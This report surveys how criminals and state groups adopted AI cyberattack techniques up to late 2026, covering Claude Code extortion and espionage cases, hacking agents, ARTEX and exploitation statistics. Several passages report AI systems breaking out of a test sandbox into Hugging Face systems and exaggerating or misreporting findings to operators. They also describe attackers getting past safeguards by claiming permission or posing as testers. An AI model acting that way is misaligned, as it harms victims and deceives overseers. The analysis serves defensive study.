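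By 2026 the models had become much stronger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as finding and exploiting flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, combined several real flaws and got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. The incident had a real victim, but it counts as a demonstration because nobody had meant to attack Hugging Face.

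*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a study by Cisco's security research group Talos, concludes from this incident that agents can attack on their own and that only malicious intent is missing. But criminals already had the intent, and some had been using agents for a year. They lacked a model this strong with its safeguards relaxed. In the hacking cases Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

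### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code, 2025

Anthropic reported the first well-documented criminal case in August 2025. One criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for ways in, collected passwords, helped decide which data to take, and wrote the ransom notes. It also read the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The published demands do not show what the victims paid.

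A person directed this operation throughout. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) adds that the criminal got in through compromised VPNs, which let staff connect remotely. The agent therefore contributed mainly after the break-in.

That November report is mostly about a different operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. The operators chose the targets, and a program they had built divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude, which scanned the networks, wrote and tested exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data. The operators had told Claude they worked for security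 companies and were testing defences. Most of the tools they connected to it were free and widely available.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but does not explain how it measured this. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, or about 3% or 4% of the total time. The share of work is a poor measure of control, because in those minutes the operator decided whether to go ahead with the break-in, and operators also approved the use of stolen passwords and chose what to take.

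Other specialists doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont, who had already criticised the MIT Sloan paper on ransomware, and others objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that defenders could look for on their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why Claude would obey attackers so reliably when ordinary users got refusals and invented answers. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had said the attackers sent thousands of requests per second. They had sent thousands in total, often several per second.

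The complaint about missing traces is fair, because without them outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the whole case. The report partly answers Tentler's question. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude did exaggerate its findings, report passwords that failed and present public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

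### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

Criminals may have come close to using an AI-built zero-day exploit in the spring of 2026. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several prominent cybercriminals had been planning to attack many organisations at once through a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Their exploit, a short program, bypassed the second step of a two-step login. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and believes it may have prevented the attack.

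Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it does not think they used its own model, Gemini. The exploit contained tutorial-style explanations, very tidy formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of code from a language model. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but they don't show who found the flaw. Google infers that AI found it from the type of flaw. The developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which ordinary scanning software tends to miss and language models can increasingly detect. Experienced people also find such mistakes, so the claim that AI found the flaw is plausible but much less certain.

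The exploit also required a valid username and password, so the criminals would still have needed to buy stolen credentials or collect them by phishing. Google describes a criminal as "using" the exploit in its summary but names no victim, so the case does not count as a first documented use.

### Three fast attacks in mid-2026

Two reports in the summer of 2026 described hackers who worked alone. Axios reported that in the JadePuffer case, which the cloud-security company Sysdig investigated, one person used agents to carry out most of a ransomware attack. The agents wrote exploit code, stole data and negotiated with the victim. When some of the code needed changing, an agent rewrote it in 31 seconds and continued. A Sysdig specialist thought that someone with no ransomware skills could do the same.

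Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address in JadePuffer's ransom demand, and that the attacker had failed to encrypt the data in a way that allowed recovery. If he is right, the victim could not have paid the attacker, and paying would not have recovered the data. The case would then show that an agent can do damage by itself, but not that it can make money. An experienced criminal would probably have checked the address, so the case is also weak evidence that beginners can now run a ransomware business.

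The other hacker used AI to combine several well-known ways of attacking cloud systems, and finished in 72 hours. The security company Sygnia estimated that the same attack would normally have taken weeks, but nobody carried it out without AI for comparison.

Google published a still faster case in September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected financially motivated attacker who first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and instruction files. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected passwords and access keys. They fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked more legitimate because it came from the first victim's systems. The attacker took less than six hours to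 build and launch all this, and obtained thousands of third parties' credentials.

The attack took place in the second quarter of 2026, and the evidence is better than for most such cases because Mandiant's investigators worked on the intrusion. According to CyberInsider, the investigators found the agents' speed and independence remarkable but their hacking techniques ordinary. Google also found a server with a control panel called Recon, which had sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Google had not yet seen any attacker run a system that both finds and exploits zero-days without human help.

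Speed alone is poor evidence of uplift, because criminals had automated parts of their work long before agents. Mandiant's figures for 2025 include one attacker passing access to another in 22 seconds. An agent adds most when something unexpected happens that would have stopped a script, as with the self-repairing scans in the six-hour case.

### Five groups in Anthropic's report of September 2026

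Anthropic then reported on several operations at once. The table lists the five it described in the most detail. A hacktivist is someone who hacks for a political cause.

| Group | Type of actor | What Claude did | What people did | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Criminals who demand money for stolen data | Explored networks, wrote scripts and copied data | Set general goals and made the demands | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of a software company |
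| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Scanned targets and tried to break in, with several agents at once | Set the limits for each target | 26 gigabytes from one victim, and attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Helped build an exploit, reviewed code and managed other agents | Chose political parties, media and think tanks as targets | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
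| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, classed as espionage | Searched security products for flaws and scanned foreign governments | Developed the system and took part in the break-ins | Over a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| GTG-20006 | Spies linked to the Russian state | Rebuilt malware after antivirus software detected it, and ran phishing | Directed intrusions and adjusted the instructions | Over 300,000 identity records from one government authority |

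In the first two rows, criminals used agents against real victims for money, as in the 2025 extortion case, but with less supervision. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, attackers stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. One French-speaking affiliate ran a pipeline that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords programmers had left inside.

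Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," but its cases give this only limited support. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and GTG-50020 had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and payment companies. Two members of GTG-10007 were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The hacktivist built a custom scanner for exposed access keys. None of these people was clearly a beginner. The report is much better evidence that one capable person can now do the work of several.

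The hacktivist's main exploit, which Claude helped develop and debug, used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. It created an administrator account without a valid password and worked on at least four websites in the spring of 2026. This is a better candidate than Google's case for the first documented use of an AI-built zero-day exploit, because it had victims. Anthropic does not make clear whether Claude found the flaw or only helped to exploit it. The attacker wanted to expose political opponents, not to make money.

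Several groups stole access keys from Anthropic's customers and ran their attacks at the customers' expense, which also made the activity look like the customers' own. The hacktivist worked this way for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys remove one drawback of agents for criminals, their running cost, and weaken account bans, since banning a stolen account does not identify the thief.

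These operations still used some older tools and methods. GTG-50020 had agents test websites for weaknesses without supervision, but it used a commercial service to solve CAPTCHAs when it opened fraudulent accounts. Anthropic writes that the attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. It also warns that an attack's autonomy and its harm are separate, since people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic chose the cases because they were the most notable it had found, so they cannot show how often criminals run attacks with agents.

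### "The era of autonomous attacks"

On 16 November 2026, Google published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that attackers now use AI to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on it, "all without human involvement". People who have not yet installed the update are then at risk.

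Fang and colleagues had demonstrated something close to this two years and seven months earlier, but their agent needed a description of the flaw, whereas the attackers' system works out the flaw from the update. Google attributes the activity to "bad actors", a phrase that covers both criminals and states, so the interval cannot be taken as the time criminals took to adopt the technique.

The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because Google places the current threat at Stage 5 of its own scale, where AI carries out several phases of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. An attacker can therefore fully automate exploit writing and still choose the victims and collect the money manually. The September cases fit the slogan less well than they fit the description given by John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group. He said that the attacks used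 no groundbreaking methods but exploited unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale.

### What attackers ask AI to do on an ordinary day

Case studies tend to cover spectacular attacks. Another source of evidence is the log of users' requests that coding agents keep on the computer where they run, which attackers do not always protect. Biasini and five colleagues at Talos collected many such logs from attackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The logs are unusually good evidence because they record what attackers wrote while working, when they had no buyer or rival to impress. They also cover products from several companies, while Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only the use of their own. But the logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so the most disciplined attackers are probably missing.

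The requests fell into three groups: some attackers had AI write malicious software, some used it to run existing criminal schemes on a larger scale, and many used it to look for flaws, often to claim the rewards that companies pay for reporting them. Looking for flaws to claim rewards is legal if the hunter follows the company's rules, so it is hard for a model to distinguish a criminal from a researcher. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

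Results depended heavily on the user's skill. Beginners could write malicious programs that worked but did little, and they could not improve or update them. Advanced users got sophisticated software from the same models. Forum members had also complained about AI-written code they could not fix, which supports the view that most criminals benefit from AI mainly in routine coding.

Safeguards made little difference in the logs. Attackers rarely needed a clever jailbreak, and most just wrote that they had permission. One attacker who met a refusal switched to a model without restrictions, which complied. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which overload websites with traffic, but only after the tools were finished. Biasini's team saw this with every product. Forum members, by contrast, had complained that jailbreaks stopped working within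 days. Both findings can be true if the forum members were asking for openly criminal material while the attackers in the logs made requests that a security tester might also make.

Guru and colleagues provide figures that the logs and case studies lack. Of the 832 banned Claude accounts they examined, only 54 (6.5%) had used AI for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network, while 64.7% had used it to disguise files. Lateral movement is an essential part of most large intrusions and a central skill in the Carnegie Mellon tests.

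These figures cover March 2025 to March 2026, when the pattern was shifting slowly. Between the first and second halves of that year, requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for developing tools fell by 12%. Over the same period, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. That rating combines the attacker's intent and skill, the help that the model could give and the actual or possible damage. Claude grades part of it, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts that they knew enough about, which may favour the more active attackers.

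Guru and colleagues disagree with Biasini about skill. They found only a weak correlation (0.28, where 1 is perfect) between an attacker's technical skill and the other parts of the risk score, and conclude that skill no longer separates dangerous attackers from harmless ones. But they scored what people asked for and what might have resulted, mostly without knowing whether the attack worked, while the Talos team could see how the projects turned out. A beginner can ask an agent to take over a network as easily as an expert can, and would get a high score for asking, but may still fail.

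### Do released tools shorten the lag?

Anyone can download several programs that turn a language model into a hacking agent. Their developers offer them for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Such a program does what Incalmo did in the Carnegie Mellon tests, so a criminal who uses one can skip the hardest part of building an agent.

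HexStrike AI, released in 2025, connects a language model to more than 150 existing security tools. In early September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that members of criminal forums were discussing how to use it to exploit new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that many companies use for remote access. Some said they had succeeded. If they were telling the truth, HexStrike AI was first used this way within weeks of its release. But forum members exaggerate, and Check Point relied on their posts and did not examine a victim. In the clearest later case, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a suspected Chinese state-linked attacker using HexStrike AI and a similar program, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

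There is better evidence of criminal use for PentAGI, another free program. Anthropic names it as an example of the public frameworks that GTG-50020 and the hacktivist used in 2026, and both had real victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates appear to have used their own tools.

ARTEX is newer and has spread much further. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked it to intrusions by state-aligned groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders three weeks later, because attackers had used ARTEX and similar programs in recent intrusions. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Intezer searched internet-scanning records from 1 June to 24 November for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators control the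 program. The consoles are easy to recognise by their icon. The researchers found 8,427 of them, and 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal.

The removal clearly failed to stop ARTEX. An English translation was on GitHub the same day, and by 24 November users had made more than 6,900 copies of it there. It is less clear that the removal caused the growth. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal, but 831 were already online before 8 October. If June and July were as quiet as August, about 700 of those must have appeared in September and the first week of October. ARTEX was therefore spreading quickly before its developer withdrew it, and the reports about its use by attackers also publicized it.

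An exposed console proves only that somebody installed ARTEX on a server and left its control page open to the internet. It does not show who they were, whether they had connected a language model, or whether they attacked anyone. Many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. Half of all the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, which could mean that people tried the program and lost interest, or that attackers moved to a new server. The control page was in Chinese on 80% of the consoles, but that indicates which version somebody installed, not their nationality.

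The total may also be too high or too low. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to another server was counted twice. The scan would also miss consoles run by careful criminals, who would hide the control page behind a password-protected connection. About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week. If 95% of them were harmless, the remaining 210 would still far outnumber all the criminal operations using AI agents that companies have described in detail, but nobody has measured what share is actually harmless.

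Traces of attacks are more informative than installations. According to The Hacker News, the security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 versions of ARTEX that operators had set up. Agents in these versions tried common passwords on many accounts in bursts, changed their apparent browser each time and replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. This activity would count as criminal adoption only if it could be linked to a victim and to an attacker who was neither a hired tester nor a spy.

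Releasing a tool does not guarantee that criminals will use it. SNAP_R's code was free from 2016, but there is no confirmed case of its use through the end of 2022. ARTEX offers intruders more, because it automates work they already do. State-aligned attackers had it within about four months of its first appearance in the scanning records. So far there is no confirmed case of criminals using ARTEX against a known victim.

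The release of Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product, may have done the most to shorten the lag. It became available in February 2025, and Anthropic identified the extortion case four months later, in June. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code. Claude Code needed no special hacking framework, and criminals could learn it from the same guides as any programmer. Anthropic can at least monitor how people use it and close accounts, while the developer of ARTEX cannot do either when the program runs on somebody else's server.

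## How long the lag and how large the gap were

The table lists the demonstrations from the earlier sections, with lags in months. A range means that only the year of the demonstration is known. For the five techniques with no confirmed use, the count stops in December 2022, when the evidence on them ends.

| Technique | Demonstration | First documented criminal use | Lag to first use | Routine use | First user | Evidence of first use |
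|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA reading, older software | 2003 | October 2008 at the latest | 58–69 | No reliable date | Spammers | Strong: researchers tested the product |
| CAPTCHA reading, deep learning | December 2013 | March 2017 at the latest | 39 | No reliable date | Suppliers to fraud gangs | Weak: one police account |
| SNAP_R's phishing tweets | August 2016 | None confirmed | Over 76 | Not yet | – | – |
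| Voice cloning | November 2016 | March 2019 | 28 | Not yet established | Unidentified fraudsters | Weak: an insurer's account |
| MalGAN | February 2017 | None confirmed | Over 70 | Not yet | – | – |
| Reinforcement-learning evasion | 2017 | None confirmed | At least 60 | Not yet | – | – |
| DeepLocker | August 2018 | None confirmed | Over 52 | Not yet | – | – |
| DeepPhish | 2018 | None confirmed | At least 48 | Not yet | – | – |
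| Emails by language models | 2021 | No dated first case | Unknown | About April 2025 (lag 40–51) | Unknown | For routine use, moderate: email counts and forums |
| Malware that calls a model | 2023 | November 2025 at the latest, if criminals were responsible | 23–34 | Not yet | Unknown | Weak: attacker not identified |
| Hacking agents | April 2024 | June 2025 | 14 | Not yet | One extortionist | Good: the AI company's own logs |

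Criminals have used five of the ten techniques other than emails written by language models. For those five, the lag from demonstration to first use averages just under three years, but that average leaves out the techniques criminals have not used. The Kaplan–Meier method, which counts all ten techniques for as long as each was observed, gives a median lag of about five years.

Even the median depends on weak cases. If the Shaoxing platform did not use deep learning, and spies were behind the password-stealing malware QUIETVAULT, only three of the ten techniques would have a first criminal use, too few to calculate a median.

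The completed lags get shorter over time, from about five years to 14 months. Adoption may have sped up, but the data would show some shortening even if it hadn't. A technique demonstrated in April 2024 can have a lag of at most 32 months by December 2026, so any technique from that year that criminals take longer to adopt is not yet among the completed lags.

The table omits chatbot help with ordinary programming because there is no single attack demonstration from which to measure the lag. Such help became common on criminal forums in January 2026, 38 months after ChatGPT's release.

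### When to start counting

Voice cloning shows how much the dates matter. The table gives the lag in months from four possible starts to three frauds.

| Start | March 2019: the €220,000 call | January 2020: the $35 million transfer | January 2024: Arup |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016: Adobe's demonstration | 28 | 38 | 86 |
| April 2017: Lyrebird announces a product | 23 | 33 | 81 |
| June 2018: Google's five-second system | 9 | 19 | 67 |
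| May 2019: Jemine's free program | −2 | 8 | 56 |

The negative lag means the first fraud came before the free program. The choice of end point affects the lag even more than the choice of start. Arup is the only one of the three frauds that both the victim and the police described as a deepfake. The lag from Adobe's demonstration is 86 months if that standard of proof is required and 28 months if the insurer's word is enough.

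Counting from the release of a usable product always gives a shorter lag than counting from the first paper, but it also shows how much of the delay came before that release. Routine AI-written phishing came 104 months after SNAP_R, 75 of them before ChatGPT's release and 29 after. For hacking agents, Claude Code was released ten months after the April 2024 paper, and the extortion case followed four months later. In both cases, most of the wait was for a legitimate company to release something easy to use. A forecaster watching criminals in 2016 could not have predicted when that would happen.

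### Effect and prevalence

The table separates the gap in effect from the gap in prevalence.

| Technique | Effect in the laboratory | Effect in crime | Prevalence in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing | 54% of volunteers clicked | About 2 clicks per 100 threat emails of all kinds | About half of spam and 14% of business email compromise in April 2025 |
| Voice cloning | Listeners took clone and speaker for the same person 80% of the time | No known success rate | "Distress" scams, with or without AI: 0.02% of reported US losses in 2025 |
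| Malware that calls a model | Encryption worked in 17 of 20 runs | No confirmed loss | Two families in live operations, at least one of them a state's |
| Hacking agents | Exploited 87% of 15 known flaws within five attempts | One criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations | 6.5% of 832 banned Claude accounts had used AI to move through a network |
| MalGAN | Detection fell from at least 92% to at most 0.2% | None confirmed | None confirmed by the end of 2022 |

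The prevalence gap and the effect gap can narrow at different rates. AI-written phishing is now common, but US losses from business email compromise have grown no faster than inflation, so the prevalence gap for phishing has narrowed much more than the effect gap. Hacking agents show the opposite pattern, with few documented cases but serious damage in some of them.

The effect gap is also much harder to measure. The two phishing click rates come from groups too different to compare. For voice cloning and agents, no comparison is possible because nobody has counted the criminals' failed attempts.

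### Scoring the forecasts of 2018

Brundage and colleagues did well at predicting whether the attacks would happen. Criminals have since used AI to write phishing emails, to negotiate with a ransomware victim and, probably, to imitate executives' voices. They also seem to have used it to find a software flaw, if Google is right about the exploit it reported in May 2026.

The forecast's timing is hard to judge because it included almost no dates. The first reported voice fraud came 13 months after publication and routine AI phishing came about 86 months after, and both fit a forecast of "in the future". Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become more numerous and better targeted, but they did not say by how much. AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the FBI's total in 2025, which neither confirms nor refutes that prediction.

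The predictions attached to single demonstrations did worse than the broad forecast. Neither DeepLocker nor SNAP_R had a confirmed criminal copy by the end of 2022, and IBM's forecast that malware like DeepLocker was "only a matter of time" can't be disproved because it sets no deadline. ChatGPT's release gave criminals a better tool than a system like SNAP_R. The broad forecast succeeded where the narrow ones failed because any tool could fulfil it.

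### What happens to published software flaws

Ten techniques are too few to give a reliable rate of adoption. Software flaws are a much larger sample of a similar process, in which someone shows that an attack is possible and sensors around the world later record whether attackers try it. Each published flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. The sensors cannot distinguish criminals from state attackers, so the rates below cover both.

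Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, followed 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of them (3.7%) within a year. The share was 16.5% for flaws with published exploit code and 37.1% for those with an exploit in a ready-made hacking toolkit. The share for flaws without published code, calculated from these counts, was about 2.4%.

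Part of that difference would exist even without published code, because widely used Microsoft software attracts both exploit writers and criminals. EPSS is a statistical model that accounts for the vendor and the type of flaw. In it, published code multiplies the odds of exploitation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by about 4.5, and a toolkit version multiplies them by about 7.4. A 2% chance of exploitation would rise to about 8% with published code, and to about 40% if a toolkit also included the exploit. Some people write exploits because attacks have already begun, so the code does not cause all of this increase.

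Even so, the sensors detected no attacks for at least a year on more than four in five flaws that had public exploit code. The larger increase for toolkits resembles the AI cases, where criminals ignored SNAP_R's free code but adopted finished products.

The share of software flaws that attackers target depends on how long researchers watch and what they count. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, found in 6.5 years of records that attackers had tried to exploit 6.4% of 192,035 flaws. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives a lower figure from the security company VulnCheck of 422 out of more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, all of which had been public for a year at most.

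### More flaws, faster attacks

AI has since increased the number of flaws being found. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), Garrity divides the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited by the number newly published. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Many exploited flaws are months or years old, so the ratio is not the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually use. Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for the year by 13 November, about twice as many as in all of 2025, and 1,363 exploited ones. The ratio was still about 1.4%, and a VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase in flaws to AI-assisted searching.

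The ratio held steady while the total number of flaws grew, so more flaws were exploited. VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month. The November total implies almost 200 a month since then, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

Other counts show exploitation growing more slowly than publication. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by about two thirds. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, does not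 calculate a ratio between them, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers and this raises only the count of published flaws.

Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same as the overall rate. So far, attackers don't seem to favor AI-found flaws, though many of these flaws are recent, so the rate may rise.

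Attackers can do a lot of harm even if they adopt only a few of the techniques available to them. According to the security company Tenable (2026), 31% of the data breaches in Verizon's 2026 report began with an exploited flaw.

Figures for how quickly attackers exploit published flaws differ widely. Garrity of VulnCheck puts the median time from publication to exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at the security company Recorded Future, who says the average fell from 72 hours to 24. Flaws with a median of 80 days can't average one day, because at least half of them took 80 days or more, so the two companies must be measuring different groups. VulnCheck's group includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting late.

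Both measures fell, so attackers have probably become faster. But in Garrity's data, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, even though the number of new flaws rose sharply.

Public exploit code may also be losing its value as a warning. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 supposed exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws, and reviewers most often rejected repositories because they contained no exploit code.

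### The PHP alarm of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Researchers had used AI to find the flaws, and many people expected mass break-ins.

Attackers responded at once, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, criminals who run Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, had joined in, but *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell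 Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) still reported no confirmed break-in.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed this on 26 October. Mass exploitation had not followed, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*. The clearest early attacks do not look like ordinary crime. China-linked attackers compromised 24 firewalls in four countries, as Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Other attackers took password data from a European government body and left signs of having used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

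Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) describes a related flaw that reopened the same route in late November. By 3 December, however, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted, which suggests that there had been no wave of mass break-ins.

Attackers used the flaws within days, as one forecast predicted, but the criminal wave that another predicted within weeks did not come in that time, partly because the flaws were hard to use. The analyst Adrian Sanabria thought that none of the public exploits worked, and two security companies that apparently had working ones kept them private. The alarm may also have helped to prevent the wave by pushing organisations to install the fixes and Japanese banks to go offline, but nobody can tell how many break-ins there would have been without it.

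Attackers succeeded faster with flaws in OpenEMR, free software for medical records, although these flaws attracted much less attention. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of them within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November. They broke into decoy systems that VulnCheck had set up and stole database passwords. Many of the flaws were of familiar kinds that attackers have exploited for years, and ease of use predicted success better than publicity did.

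### What the adopted techniques had in common

The next table compares the AI techniques on five features that might explain adoption.

| Technique | Adoption by criminals | Better value than the substitute | Ready-made product | Usable without AI expertise | Safeguards | Fits an existing crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-written messages | Routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot help with coding | Close to routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
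| Hacking agents | Several cases | Yes, for skilled attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice cloning | A few probable cases | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes |
| CAPTCHA software | Early use, later share unknown | Varied over time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dark AI | Some buyers, poor results | No | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Malware that calls a model | One possible case | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
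| SNAP_R | None confirmed | No clear advantage | No | No | No | Yes |
| MalGAN and reinforcement-learning evasion | None confirmed | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepPhish | None confirmed | Unknown | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepLocker | None confirmed | No | No | No | No | No |

Every technique with clear criminal use was available as a ready-made product and took little skill to use, while the ignored techniques had neither feature. Because the two features always occur together in the table, it cannot show which of them matters. Even together, they do not guarantee adoption. Dark AI had both, but buyers lost interest because it worked no better than a jailbroken ChatGPT.

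How much a technique cost compared with its substitute helps to explain that failure, as well as the spammers' switch from CAPTCHA software to paid workers. The absolute price explains little, since SNAP_R was cheap too. Every technique except DeepLocker fit an existing crime, so that fit hardly separates the groups.

The techniques subject to the most safeguards are also the most widely used, but this is because popular commercial products have safeguards, while MalGAN had no safeguards and no users. A fair test of whether safeguards reduce use would compare the same product with and without them. The closest evidence is forum members' frustration with short-lived jailbreaks, which suggests that safeguards do hinder use.

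These patterns come from about a dozen techniques, and anyone who judges today whether a technique was good value already knows whether criminals adopted it. The techniques are also not a random sample. SNAP_R, MalGAN and DeepLocker became well known because they were novel, and criminals often have no use for novel methods. Hacking agents are in the table partly because criminals used them. The table omits hundreds of forgotten demonstrations, most of which criminals probably ignored, so the true adoption rate is likely to be well below the five in ten found here.

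## What capability evaluations can and cannot forecast

AI companies test a model before criminals can get hold of it, so if test scores reliably predicted later crime, banks, police and software makers would have time to prepare. The tests measure abilities that are relevant to crime, but how many criminals will use a model, and what they will gain from it, depends mostly on factors the tests don't measure.

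### What the tests measure

The evaluations that need the fewest resources are sets of questions about subjects such as encryption, malware and network protocols. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider these question sets useful for comparing versions of a model during development, but a poor guide on their own to what an attacker could do with the model.

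Capture-the-flag contests test practical hacking skill. The organisers hide a short piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants solve the task by retrieving it. Scores can rise quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Scores also depend heavily on the contest. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, which is for high-school students, but failed every task in PlaidCTF, which is for professionals.

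Simulated networks, such as the ten the Carnegie Mellon team built, require a model to complete many steps in order. Models often fail because they lose track of what they have done or do not recover from a simple mistake. Most evaluations still test one skill at a time. Some also let the model read a program's source code, and their results do not reliably carry over to systems whose code an attacker cannot see.

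An uplift study gives one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compares how well they do. This design comes closest to measuring uplift because it compares the model with what people could use instead. They are expensive, however, and models improve while the studies are under way. Bengio and colleagues describe several uplift studies in biology. The early ones found little or no benefit, but a later one found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for weapons work. Researchers cannot run a realistic study of some cyberattacks because they cannot recruit a spy agency to take part.

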